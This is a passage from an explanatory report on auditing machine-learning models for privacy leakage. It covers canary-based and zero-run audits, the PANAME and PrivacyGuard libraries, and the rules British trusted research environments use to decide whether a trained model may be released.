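- **Few people are exposed.** A program publishes one randomly chosen record in full. The auditor learns about that record but has to guess about the others.
- **Bad outcomes are rare.** A program usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the whole dataset. A single run will probably look harmless.
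- **Records interfere with each other.** A program adds up a list of zeros and ones and reveals only whether the total is odd. Someone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last. The auditor, who doesn't know how the other coins landed, learns nothing.

A one-run audit of any of these programs would do little better than chance. Keinan and colleagues found that interference is a particularly large obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run, because DP-SGD adds the gradients of many examples together. An attacker who already knows nearly all the training data could therefore be more successful than the audit suggests.

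Later methods narrow the gap. Melis and colleagues test the whole curve of possible TPRs and FPRs instead of a single pair of ε and δ, which raises the lower limits when the training noise is Gaussian. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a related change to the guessing game, in which the developer includes one canary from each set and the auditor has to guess which one.

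### Canaries for language models

Early one-run audits of language models detected almost no privacy leakage. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suspected that the choice of canaries was the cause. The canaries usually consisted of random tokens, which may be quite common elsewhere in the training data, so the model's behaviour reveals little about whether it saw the canary.

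Panda and colleagues made each canary from an opening followed by one secret token, and compared five ways of choosing that token. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a proven ε of 4, included about half of 1,000 canaries in the training data, and made 100 guesses about which canaries had been included. The auditor saw only the finished model's output probabilities. The table shows the average result for two datasets and two fine-tuning methods.

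| Secret token | Average lower limit on ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| A token newly added to the model's vocabulary | 0.97 |
| A token that rarely follows the one before it | 0.54 |
| A token that is rare in the training data | 0.49 |
| The token that the model considers least likely | 0.23 |
| A random token | 0.09 |

The new tokens work well because the model learns about them only from the canaries. The audit is valid because differential privacy has to protect unusual text too. But no real patient's letter contains such a token, so the result represents an extreme case.

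The audit's result also depends on how the developer trains the model. The lower limit on ε was zero when training used each canary only about once and 0.91 when it used each about ten times, although the proved ε was 4 in both cases. Training the model to predict only the secret gave a limit of 0.84, while training it to predict the opening as well gave zero. An audit may therefore detect no leakage, even with good canaries, if the model is trained on each text only once, as many language models are in pretraining.

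The number of guesses also limits the ε that an audit can establish. With 100 guesses, even if all were correct, Panda and colleagues could have established an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so their audit could not have disproved the claim of ε = 4, however badly the program had failed. An auditor should calculate this limit before training and plan for enough guesses to raise it above the claimed value.

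Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are easy to detect and similar to real text. They asked a language model to write texts like those in the private dataset, but made it choose unlikely words more often than usual. For a hospital, this would produce strange but recognisable medical letters. The developer needs to know only the general format of the real letters, so making the canaries uses none of the privacy budget. Staff can also read the canaries freely, and can plant several copies of the same one to test how well the training protects a secret that occurs more than once.

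Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails with LoRA and found these canaries easier to detect and extract than earlier types. Their main experiments did not use differential privacy, so they show that the canaries reveal memorisation but not how close an audit's estimate could come to a proved ε.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the model that the developer will release, so that the audit applies to that model and the developer does not have to train another. Planting them in a separate test version would not reveal mistakes made only in the final run. However, a hospital's report-writing tool might reproduce an invented diagnosis from a canary, which could be dangerous. The hospital could reasonably choose the test version if it uses exactly the same program and settings for both.

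The auditor can use the same canaries to test synthetic data. If the hospital wants to publish artificial letters written by its model, the auditor can fine-tune a second model on those letters and check whether this second model gives higher probabilities to the included canaries than to the excluded ones. This test can detect slight influences spread over many letters, which a search for copied phrases would miss.

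### Auditing without training anything

An outside auditor usually can't add canaries to the training data. The zero-run audit developed by Cebere and colleagues instead uses a finished model, a fixed set of known members and a fixed set of known non-members. They liken auditing with canaries to a randomised trial and zero-run auditing to an observational study. Because membership isn't assigned at random in a zero-run audit, the auditor has to separate leakage from any other differences between members and non-members.

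The correction relies on a propensity score, π, which is the probability that a text is a member judging by the text alone. The auditor estimates it with a classifier that has no access to the model under audit. The odds of membership, given both the text and the model, are then

π / (1 − π) × (the evidence from the model, at most e^ε)

Suppose the style of a letter gives π = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A model with ε = 1 can raise the odds to at most 10.9 to 1. An auditor who attributed these odds entirely to the model would calculate ε = ln(10.9), or about 2.4.

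Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections. The global correction subtracts the largest possible effect of the differences from the measured ε. If every π is between 0.2 and 0.8, the auditor subtracts ln(4), or 1.39. This is safe but often leaves nothing of the measured ε, because it subtracts as much for every text as for the most obvious one.

The pointwise correction randomly discards guesses, more often when the text alone reveals the answer. The version used in the experiments always keeps a guess about a text with π = 0.5, but keeps one with a probability of 25% when π = 0.8 and about 1% when π = 0.99. The auditor then analyses the remaining correct guesses much as in a one-run audit.

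In a simulation with a known privacy level, the uncorrected audit reported more leakage than was possible once the differences between members and non-members grew large enough. Both corrected audits stayed within the true limit, and the pointwise version remained informative at larger differences than the other.

Cebere and colleagues then audited a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, at three points in training. The non-members were passages written by another GPT-2 model. The table gives lower bounds on μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. The ranges come from six ways of estimating π.

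| Passes over the training data | μ without correction | μ with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The uncorrected figures are much too high to serve as lower limits. At an FPR of 1%, a μ of 1.86 corresponds to a TPR of 32%, while 0.67 corresponds to about 5%. The corrected figures still rise with further training, which is good evidence of growing memorisation because the texts were the same each time. In the audit of image classifiers, measured leakage was much lower when the developer trained only the last layer (a μ of 0.03 to 0.08) than when the developer trained the whole model from scratch (0.58 to 0.62).

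The method assumes that the auditor knows for certain which texts are members, that the texts are independent of each other, and that similar texts occur among both members and non-members. Cebere and colleagues compared the Enron emails with the spam-research collection that Hayes and colleagues had used in their extraction tests. Classifiers could tell the two apart with an AUC of about 0.98. The corrected lower limit was zero, so this comparison could not show leakage even if the model had leaked a great deal.

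Near-copies can make an audit underestimate leakage, which is the opposite of the error caused by mismatched sets. In a collection of wildlife photographs, many pictures are consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame was in the training data and the next was not, the model may respond to both in the same way, so the audit finds little leakage even if the model has memorised the animal.

The estimates of π are the weakest point. If the classifier misses a difference between the sets, the auditor attributes that difference to the model and overstates the leakage. If the classifier overestimates the difference, the audit only becomes less sensitive. Cebere and colleagues allow for random error in the estimates, but nobody can prove that a classifier has found every difference. They recommend comparing several classifiers and publishing them, so that critics can look for differences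 the auditor missed.

A zero-run audit is most useful to a regulator or customer who knows part of the training data and can find similar texts that the developer did not use. A developer who can still choose at random which examples to train on is better off with a one-run audit, because it needs fewer assumptions.

### What a low result means

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 4 and the hospital's audit gives a lower limit of 0.1. The hospital cannot determine from the audit alone whether the attack was weak, the canaries were hard to detect, or the model really leaks very little. In Panda and colleagues' experiments, an auditor using only random tokens would have measured an average ε of 0.09, while new tokens gave a value about ten times as high.

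A low result doesn't confirm the vendor's claim either. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their mislabelled digit hadn't exposed the faulty program, another example might have.

The hospital can rule out some explanations by running the same audit on a version trained without differential privacy. If the audit finds little in that version too, the attack or the canaries are probably at fault. For Pythia 160M without differential privacy, Panda and colleagues' attack identified only 1.2% of the random-token canaries at an FPR of 1%, about as many as guessing would. With new tokens, it identified 60.8%. An auditor who made this comparison would have had reason not to rely on the random tokens.

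A method that performs well in this comparison can still give a low audit result. When Panda and colleagues trained the same model, Pythia 160M, with a proved ε of 4, even the new tokens gave a lower limit of only 0.40, less than half the figure for the larger GPT-2 models. The private version of Pythia 160M had learned its task badly, and models that learned worse tended to have lower audit results. An audit of a poorly trained model may therefore give a reassuring figure that would not hold for a better-trained one.

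The hospital should record the result as "ε is at least 0.1, at 95% confidence, against this attack", and keep the vendor's figure of 4 as the upper limit if the proof and code appear sound. It should also record the type and number of canaries, the number of guesses, the value of δ and the auditor's access to the model, so that it can repeat the audit if a stronger attack is developed and compare the results.

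A lower limit above the claimed ε is much easier to interpret than one below it, because it would rarely occur by chance if the guarantee were true. The hospital should first check that the coin flips were random and that the auditor did not choose the threshold after seeing the answers. If the audit was sound, the vendor has to find the error before the hospital can rely on the guarantee.

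## Audit software: PANAME and PrivacyGuard

Most of the attacks covered so far began as code for a research paper. A hospital that wants to use one has to find the code, adapt it to its own model and check that it still works. Audit libraries reduce this effort by offering several attacks through one interface, which also makes the tests easier to repeat after each retraining. Two recent examples are PrivacyGuard, which Melis and colleagues at Meta presented in October 2025, and PANAME, which four French public bodies released in December 2026.

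### Early scores

Song and Marn (2020) announced a test module for TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for differentially private training, in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*. The module ran membership inference on classifiers without training extra models and gave each classifier a single vulnerability score. On CIFAR-10, the score could rise while accuracy on new images stayed the same, and even very small amounts of DP-SGD noise lowered the score. A single score can help a developer choose between training settings, but it can't identify which patients are exposed. Also in 2020, Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal proposed a score for each record, the probability that the record is a member of the training set given the model's output. If half the candidates are members and a certain output is three times as common for members as for non-members, a record with that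 output scores 75%. They estimated how common each output was across a whole class, so unlike LiRA, their score doesn't account for some records in a class being more difficult than others.

### Why the French bodies built PANAME

CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the announcement that launched the project, lists three obstacles for companies that want to audit their models. The research literature is large and scattered, so finding a suitable attack takes time and expertise that small companies may lack. Published code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it in production. There is also no standard way to program the tests, so it is hard to compare results between companies.

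The partners gave themselves 18 months to build a common library. PEReN, a state unit that specialises in digital regulation, does most of the programming, and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks on IT systems. A research project led by the computer-science institute Inria provides the scientific direction. CNIL manages the collaboration and handles the legal questions.

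In early 2026, CNIL and its partners invited organisations in the EU to try the library on their own models, without payment. Applicants had to fill in a form of three or four pages for each type of model. It is a useful checklist for any audit, because it covers:

- the type, format and volume of the data, any personal or confidential information in it, and the legal basis for training on it
- the model's architecture, size, training method, purpose and intended users
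- the attacks to try, and any earlier analysis of the risk
- the access available, including whether the tester can see internal values such as the loss or gradients
- whether the organisation can supply shadow models and, if not, what prevents it
- the computers, staff and working days available.

The form offered three main options for access. The library could load the model directly, call it through an internal interface, or work from predictions the organisation had already computed. The last option would suit a hospital that doesn't want to connect outside software to its model, but it rules out attacks in which each query depends on the previous answer, such as the face reconstruction in CNIL's example.

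The call also warned that testing a model trained on personal data may itself count as processing personal data under the GDPR. CNIL considered that the trial's tests could qualify as scientific research, so it presumed they were compatible with the original purpose of training the model. Participants still had to document a legal basis and make sure that nobody used the results to make decisions about individuals. CNIL's examples of suitable safeguards included a secure environment, access for authorised staff only and a log of their actions. A hospital that later uses the library for a routine audit shouldn't assume that the research argument covers it, but the same safeguards make sense because a successful attack may reveal a patient's diagnosis to the tester.

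### The first version of PANAME

The partners published PANAME as open-source software on 7 December 2026, as Lausson reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* describes an audit in five steps, which a hospital could apply as follows:

1. Connect the model. PANAME has ready-made connectors for models behind an OpenAI-style interface, for models in GGUF (a file format for running language models on one's own computers) and for classifiers built with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.
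2. Set up the data. For a membership test, the hospital needs records that were in the training data and comparable records that were not.
3. Run the attacks. PANAME offers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, among others, with black-box or white-box access.
4. Compute risk metrics from the results of the attacks.
5. Generate a report, which the hospital can add to the file it keeps for CNIL.

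The choice of connector affects which tests are possible. An interface that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities that many attacks need. GGUF files often compress a model by making its parameters less precise, so the hospital should test the same version that its doctors will use. If its disease classifier is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the hospital would probably have to write its own connector.

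Data Governance Signal names the families of attacks but not the specific attacks or metrics. "Membership inference" could therefore mean LiRA or a single threshold on the loss, and in Carlini and colleagues' tests the loss threshold found no members at a low FPR. Before relying on a report, the hospital should check PANAME's code to see which attack the tool ran and whether the metrics include the TPR at a low FPR.

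About thirty volunteer companies tried the library before its release. CNIL had planned the trial mainly to adapt the software to its users' needs, so the trial is not evidence that the attacks detect most leaks. The partners warn that a negative result cannot definitively rule out leakage. Data Governance Signal advises companies to treat the results as one part of a risk assessment, not as proof of anonymity.

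### How PrivacyGuard works

PrivacyGuard works with PyTorch models, including language models, and keeps attacks separate from analyses. An attack module loads the data, runs the attack and saves the results in a standard format, for example as a score for each record. Programs called analysis nodes then calculate metrics from these results and prepare summary reports.

The separation saves computation because the attack usually takes the most of it. Suppose a hospital trains 64 shadow models, reports the attack's AUC and then learns that it should have reported the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. It can calculate the new figure from the saved scores in minutes. If it chose poor comparison records, though, it would have to run the attack on new ones. The saved scores need protection because they come with a list of who was in the training data.

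For classifiers, PrivacyGuard includes LiRA, RMIA and a lighter attack that needs no extra training. Melis and colleagues suggest a quick analysis for a rough estimate of leakage from a finished model, and shadow-model attacks for a closer look. The attack module also supports label inference, in which the attacker tries to infer a record's label.

For language models, the library has three kinds of tests. The simplest is the usual passage test, with exact or approximate matching. Another calculates extraction probabilities with Hayes and colleagues' shortcut. The third simulates an attacker who has training texts with the personal details blanked out and tries to get the model to fill them in. This threat is realistic for a hospital that shares pseudonymised letters with researchers and then publishes a model trained on the originals.

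The analyses report the AUC, the attack's accuracy, extraction rates and an "empirical epsilon", an estimate of ε based on the attack's success. Melis and colleagues see this estimate as an alternative to the worst-case limits of differential privacy, which they consider too pessimistic for many real uses. However, the estimate is only a measurement and doesn't limit leakage.

### Reading PrivacyGuard's results

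The examples in the PrivacyGuard paper illustrate how much the results depend on settings.

Melis and colleagues used seven shadow models to run LiRA on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The full version reached an AUC of 0.61 and the offline version 0.53. When the full version flagged 1% of members, the reported ε was 2.37, which corresponds to an FPR of about 0.09%. Carlini and colleagues had found 8.4% of members at nearly the same FPR, in a classifier that was better at labelling new images. They probably found more because they used 256 shadow models, so a hospital that copied the seven-model setup could greatly underestimate the leakage.

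RMIA did better than offline LiRA, with an AUC of 0.57. Melis and colleagues say that both attacks used the same number of shadow models, but elsewhere in the paper they give three for RMIA and seven for LiRA.

They also ran RMIA with two values of a setting called α, an estimate of how much a model's predictions change when it trains on a record. The choice hardly affected the AUC, but it had a large effect on the estimate of ε at a TPR of 1%:

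| Setting | AUC | 95% interval for ε |
|---|---|---|
| Default α | 0.567 | −0.75 to 1.76 |
| Automatically chosen α | 0.568 | −0.70 to 0.70 |

A negative estimate means the attack flagged a larger share of non-members than of members. Both intervals include zero, so neither shows any leakage at this threshold, although the AUC was clearly better than guessing.

Readers could easily miss this uncertainty in PrivacyGuard's summary figure. The software estimates ε at nearly 200 thresholds, calculates a 95% interval for each by repeatedly resampling the records, and reports the highest upper end as the empirical epsilon. A proper lower limit on ε has to come from the lower end of an interval, and choosing the highest of many results also favors those that are high by chance. An estimate that tends to be too high may still be useful as an early warning, but a hospital that used it to accuse a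 vendor of violating a guarantee of ε = 1 could be wrong.

The resampling method also assumes that the results for different records are independent. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when one model has trained on all the records at once, as in their own CIFAR-10 example. PrivacyGuard therefore includes a second method, the improved one-run audit that tests the whole curve of TPRs and FPRs. In a demonstration with 2,000 artificial scores, this method gave an ε of 5.36 from 249 correct guesses. But here too, Melis and colleagues tried different numbers of guesses and kept the highest result. A hospital checking a vendor's claim should use the second method and fix the number of guesses in advance.

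The language-model example shows that using the same test doesn't guarantee the same result. Melis and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on 10,000 Enron emails, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 4.5% of the suffixes exactly, whereas Hayes and colleagues had reported 3.07% for the same model and email collection. Melis and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to how testers select and clean the emails, steps that the earlier paper did not fully describe. A hospital should therefore save its data-preparation code with the audit report.

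The same example supports measuring probabilities. When the model chose each token at random from the 40 most likely ones, a single attempt produced about 2% of the suffixes. But 6.8% of the suffixes each had more than a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt, so an attacker would have at least an even chance of extracting any given one of them within 69 attempts.

### What an audit costs

Free software doesn't make the attacks cheap to run. Suppose the hospital's disease classifier takes 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning its report-writing model takes 12 hours. Shadow models that match the originals would take this long:

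| Number of shadow models | Disease classifier | Report-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in PrivacyGuard's RMIA example | 1 hour | 1.5 days |
| 7, as in its LiRA example | 2.3 hours | 3.5 days |
| 64 | 21 hours | 32 days |
| 256 | 3.6 days | 128 days |

The hospital has the resources to run a full LiRA test on the classifier. For the report-writing model, RMIA with a few shadow models is more realistic, unless the hospital can rent many processors at once.

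Extraction tests need no shadow models, but the computation they require depends on the tester's access to the model. Testing 10,000 passages takes 10,000 passes through the model if the tester can see its probabilities. If the interface returns only text, the same test could take 30 million attempts, at 3,000 per passage.

*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by using artificial records as non-members. The auditor needs access to only part of the training data and doesn't have to find real records that the model hasn't seen. As in a zero-run audit, the auditor must allow for any differences between the training records and the artificial ones besides membership.

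Staff time is harder to estimate. Someone has to connect the model, prepare the comparison records and investigate surprising results. A hospital that has lost its original training code may have to rebuild that code before training any shadow models.

### Choosing a tool

| | PANAME | PrivacyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box or white-box | Mainly the model's output probabilities; generated text for simple extraction tests |
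| Models | Language models via OpenAI-style interfaces or GGUF; PyTorch classifiers | PyTorch models, including language models |
| Shadow models | Users may have to supply them for some attacks | None for the quick attack; several for LiRA and RMIA |
| Results | Risk metrics and a report | AUC, accuracy, extraction rates and estimates of ε, some with confidence intervals |
| Upkeep | First version released in December 2026; workshop planned for early 2027 | Version 0.0.2 in spring 2026; automatic tests of every update |

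PANAME is the natural starting point for a hospital that has to justify itself to CNIL, because its reports follow a procedure the regulator helped design. PrivacyGuard is better for checking a claimed ε. A hospital with enough time could run a membership test in both. If the results differ widely with the same records and a similar attack, one of the setups probably contains a mistake.

Some older libraries have a different focus. According to Melis and colleagues' comparison, ML-Doctor and Amulet cover a wide range of attacks but do not estimate ε. DP-Auditorium tests differentially private programs by searching for two similar datasets that give very different results. It can find programming errors, but it must run the program dozens of times, which is impractical when each run trains a large model. privacytrustlab's *Privacy Meter* is closer to PrivacyGuard and includes membership attacks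 from the research group that developed RMIA.

Melis and colleagues say they knew of no other open library for extraction attacks on language models. One alternative, the code library in SAFR AI Lab's *Pandora's White-Box*, covers both extraction and membership inference. aidotse's *LeakPro* is for organisations that share models or synthetic datasets. British secure research environments have their own tool, SACRO-ML.

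Any of these projects could stop being maintained. In October 2020, the security company Trail of Bits launched PrivacyRaven, a library for simulating privacy attacks on deep-learning systems (*PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest*, 2020). The company's catalogue entry, *PrivacyRaven*, now describes the project as on hiatus. An abandoned library may still run, but it won't include newer attacks, so its reassuring results become less meaningful each year.

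Meta describes PrivacyGuard as ready for production, and automated tests cover more than 90% of its core code, but it is at version 0.0.2, so its interface may still change. PANAME is planned as an 18-month project ending in December 2026, so organisations that plan to rely on it should ask who will maintain it after that. With either tool, the hospital should record the exact version it used. Privacy Meter has no numbered releases on its code-hosting page, so its users would have to save a copy of the code.

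### Decisions the software leaves open

The user still has to choose the comparison records, and should run the word-count check on them before any attack.

The hospital also has to choose settings that match its threat model and decide which records or canaries to test. An outsider with a web account has black-box access and a limited number of queries, but if the hospital publishes the model, it needs white-box tests.

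If the software finds no leakage, the hospital can check its setup by running the same audit on a test version of the model, deliberately overtrained on a few hundred records. If the software finds no leakage there either, the hospital may have mixed up the membership labels or passed the wrong outputs to the attack.

EU law sets no numerical limit on leakage, so someone at the hospital has to decide what level is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results, and record the reasons with the score.

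## Approving models for release from British secure research environments

In Britain, researchers who study health, tax, education or police records often have to work inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computer system that they can log in to but cannot copy data from. When they want to take out a result, such as a table for a paper, a staff member called an output checker examines it first. Some researchers now train models in TREs and want to take those out too, for instance to test them on another hospital's patients, so output checkers must also decide whether to release each model.

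### Why the rules for tables do not suit models

Output checkers have clear rules for ordinary results. Under *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, reviewers at UK LLC, an environment for data from long-running population studies, reject any output with a count below 10 people, including zero. A count of 2 may describe two recognisable people, and a zero can reveal something about a whole group. For example, if no patient on a ward tested negative, all of them tested positive. By contrast, *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, classes the coefficients of statistical models as safe to release without further checks.

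Trained models are usually too large and complex for this kind of inspection. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models*, a 2022 draft from the GRAIMATTER project, gives the example of decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into final groups, called leaves, and makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. A checker could confirm, with a lot of work, that no leaf describes only one person. This kind of check may be impossible for a random forest, which combines many trees, because a person can share a leaf with others in every tree and still be the only one with that combination of leaves.

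*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that a model may leak private data even if it looks harmless. Outsiders can attack a model after its release, and a dishonest researcher could hide patient records in its parameters.

### What GRAIMATTER recommended

DARE UK, a publicly funded programme for research on sensitive data, paid for GRAIMATTER. In earlier interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign environments, members of the team had found no mature procedures for checking models. The final recommendations, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues' *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, appeared in September 2022. The second draft divides the work as follows:

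| Stage | Researchers | Staff of the environment | Data owners and ethics committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | Agree on an approach with the staff, explain the risks and benefits in their application, and sign a declaration that covers models | Estimate the cost of the checks and set aside data that the researchers never see | Approve the controls and the level of risk at which a model must not leave |
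| During the project | Train the model and describe its inputs in a standard format | Check the model, simulate attacks, and keep a copy of the software that produced it | – |
| After release | Report changes in how they use the model | List the model in a public register of data uses | – |

All these groups should also take a course on the risks.

The main decision before a project starts is how to control leakage. With "query controls", outsiders never receive the model. They use it through a secure web service that limits who can send queries and how many, which rules out white-box attacks. Developers can also build the model into other software, such as a medical device's, but attackers can get around this protection more easily. In either case, an outside party should test the limits.

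"Identifiability controls" are meant to make the model itself safe enough to release. Researchers can train it with differential privacy or on aggregated data, or use safer versions of standard software. They can also train it however they like, but may then have to retrain it several times before it passes the attack tests.

Before a model with identifiability controls can leave the environment, staff confirm that it works as described by running it on the data they set aside. They also compare its size with that of the training data, search the file for patients' values, read the training code and check the file type. These steps mainly catch accidents and smuggling, so staff still need simulated attacks to measure memorisation. If the privacy method uses random noise, staff choose the random seed (the number from which the computer generates the noise), because someone who knows the seed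 might be able to recompute the noise and remove it.

These recommendations are precautionary. The GRAIMATTER team found no published example of a data breach from a trained model, and attributed this to how new such models were, especially in health care.

### Models that contain training records

Some saved models contain training records, which anyone who opens the file can read without mounting an attack. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, might predict whether a patient will survive by finding the five most similar patients in its training data and counting how many of them survived, so the saved model must contain those patients' records. A support-vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and typically stores the training records that determine the boundary's position.

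One of GRAIMATTER's case studies describes a model of this kind that predicted survival after hospital admission. The output checkers noticed patient data in the model file and refused to release the model, so the researchers had to find another approach. A membership test that used only the model's predictions could have given a reassuring result even though the file contained complete records.

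For models that need their training records to make predictions, DARE UK's draft recommends differential privacy, aggregated training data, or synthetic data produced with differential privacy. The draft misleadingly includes deep learning in this category. An ordinary neural network can make predictions without its training records, but it may have memorised some of them, so testers have to measure how much.

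A later classification, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by the type of output they produce, so that staff can assess an unfamiliar model by identifying its group. For models that store data, it suggests that researchers anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or that the environment let trusted users query the model without receiving it. For some other groups, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

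### Warnings before training

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software that can warn researchers before they train a risky model. Its SafeModel component contains versions of decision trees, random forests, support-vector machines and neural networks that work like the originals but warn about settings likely to cause leakage. For example, the standard decision-tree software allows leaves with only one patient by default. Each environment stores its own limits in a file that researchers cannot edit. For model types with a differentially private training method, SafeModel uses that method automatically. It also detects when someone has changed a model's settings without retraining it.

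In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) investigated which settings are risky. They trained decision trees, random forests and a third type of tree-based model on six datasets, most of them medical, and attacked the models using LiRA with 100 shadow models. Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. One resulting rule flags a decision tree if it can grow more than seven levels deep, have leaves of seven or fewer patients and split groups of 15 or fewer.

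Preen and Smith derived the rules from one dataset of intensive-care patients and used them to predict which settings would be in the riskiest fifth on the other five datasets. The predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, but calling every setting low-risk would have been right 80% of the time. For decision trees, 23% to 32% of the flagged settings were not in the riskiest fifth.

False warnings do little harm if other settings work as well. For random forests on one dataset, avoiding all the flagged settings would lower the best model's AUC on its medical task by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. An environment can therefore reasonably ask researchers to justify a flagged setting, even though a model with unflagged settings may also leak.

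### A leaf with three patients

A checker can examine a trained model's structure without attacking it. Preen and Smith adapted three such checks from the rules for tables and regressions.

Suppose researchers train a decision tree on 600 patients to predict a disease. One leaf contains patients over 80 who live in a certain district and have been in hospital at least twice. Only three of the 600 fit this description, and all three have the disease, so the model gives anyone who fits it a 100% probability of having the disease. Someone who knows that an 84-year-old neighbour took part in the study and fits the description can infer her diagnosis. The first check counts the patients in each leaf. If the threshold is 10, this leaf fails, as a table cell containing three patients would.

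If the researchers set the minimum leaf size to 10 and retrain, the tree can no longer separate these three patients from 11 similar ones. If five of the 11 have the disease, the combined leaf has 14 patients, eight of them ill, and the model's prediction falls to 57%.

The second check looks for predictions that are too certain, which correspond to zeros in a table. Another leaf might hold 40 patients, none of whom has the disease. The leaf is large enough, but the model gives its patients a 0% probability of being ill, which reveals that anyone known to be in that group does not have the disease. Preen and Smith flag a model if it gives any class a probability below the threshold count divided by the number of training records, here 10/600, or about 1.7%. If one of the 40 patients were ill, the probability would be 2.5% and the leaf would pass.

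The third check compares the number of records with the number of parameters. For regressions, environments typically require at least 10 more records than parameters, so a model trained on 600 patients can have up to 590 parameters. A tree with 50 splits has 50 cut-off values, such as age 80, and passes even if the variable chosen at each split counts as another parameter. A forest of 100 such trees has at least 5,000 parameters and fails. Even with an average of six splits per tree, the forest would have at least 600 parameters and fail.

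For a forest, the checker can count the training patients who receive the same prediction instead of those who share a leaf. A patient might share one leaf with 11 others and another with 14, yet be the only person in both. If her overall prediction is also unique, the check flags the model.

### How well the structural checks predict leakage

Preen and Smith compared the structural checks with LiRA's results for about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Models that the combined checks flagged generally had higher LiRA scores, and almost none scored zero. However, many unflagged models also scored above zero, so passing the checks does not show that a model is safe.

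A score above zero is weak evidence of leakage, because random guessing also identifies some members. Preen and Smith therefore tested which results were unlikely to be chance. LiRA's true-positive rate was statistically significant for only 451 combinations at one low false-positive rate, and for 97 at a stricter one. Among the significant results, the difference between flagged and unflagged models disappeared.

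The datasets may have been too small for this test. One had 583 patients, split into three groups, so a single false alarm would put the false positive rate above 0.1%. The study therefore cannot establish whether the structural checks predict leakage that exposes only a few patients.

Preen and Smith found clearer results with another measure. They ranked all the records by how confidently LiRA called them members, then compared the share of true members at the top and bottom. Even when they used only the top and bottom 0.1% of records, the difference was significant for 90% of flagged models and more than 55% of unflagged ones. An attack can score well on this measure by recognising only non-members. Still, the result is a good reason to run attacks on models that pass the structural checks.

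### Simulated attacks and the checker's report

SACRO-ML's second component, Attacks, includes LiRA and a "worst-case" membership test that needs less computation. The worst-case test trains an attack program to distinguish known members from non-members using the model's outputs. Smith and colleagues intend it as an upper limit on the risk, since a real attacker would rarely know who was in the training data. But the test assumes the worst case only about the attacker's knowledge. It does not use shadow models to estimate how difficult each record is, so LiRA may find members that it misses.

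The software also tests attribute inference by the method in CNIL's income example, except that the attacker gives no answer if no value stands out. SACRO-ML then divides the attack's success rate on training patients by its success rate on unseen patients. If the attacker correctly fills in smoking status for 12% of training patients and 8% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests leakage, while a ratio of 1 suggests that the model has only learned a general pattern. A checker should also look at how many patients were used to calculate the ratio.

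When researchers ask to release a model, SafeModel produces a detailed report for the checker, who compares the results with the level of risk that the data owner approved. For example, if the software shows a warning about leaf size but the attacks find nothing, the checker could ask the researchers to retrain the model with larger leaves and resubmit it.

### Which environments release models

The Eastern England Secure Data Environment, which holds health data, has a procedure for releasing models. In the version published in March (Eastern England SDE, 2026), researchers document the model's purpose and training and submit the required files. Output checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse.

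The environment prepared for this in a 14-month project with £393,725 of funding, which also paid for work on the environment's design and on checking ordinary results. DARE UK's *VISTA*, a summary of the project, reports that the team safely trained models and exported their outputs, but does not give the number of models approved or refused. In a report on the trial, Clarke and colleagues found that the model checks could fit into researchers' work without disrupting it, but that users needed clearer guidance and better introductory material.

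UK LLC takes the opposite approach. Its December 2025 policy lets researchers bring models into the environment but forbids them to take any out, whatever the type or purpose. This protects participants from leaks through released models and spares staff from judging each one. It also prevents researchers from testing their models on outside data or using them in clinics. The ban covers even a decision tree with three leaves that each contain many people, which might reveal no more than a table that UK LLC would release. UK LLC describes the policy as still evolving.

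Where release is possible, researchers need to plan for it early. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* warns that changing plans during a project can require a new governance review and increase costs.

The checks also need skilled staff, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper for managers, describes model checking as a specialist activity. GRAIMATTER suggested that environments share a group of experts, outsource the most technical work and charge researchers for the checks. The structural checks take much less computing time than attacks with shadow models, because they need only the finished model and its training data.

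*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer framework that could help environments decide where to focus this effort. It assigns 28 recommendations to particular roles, ranks them by priority, and sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak could cause.

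## Leaks that tests on training data do not measure

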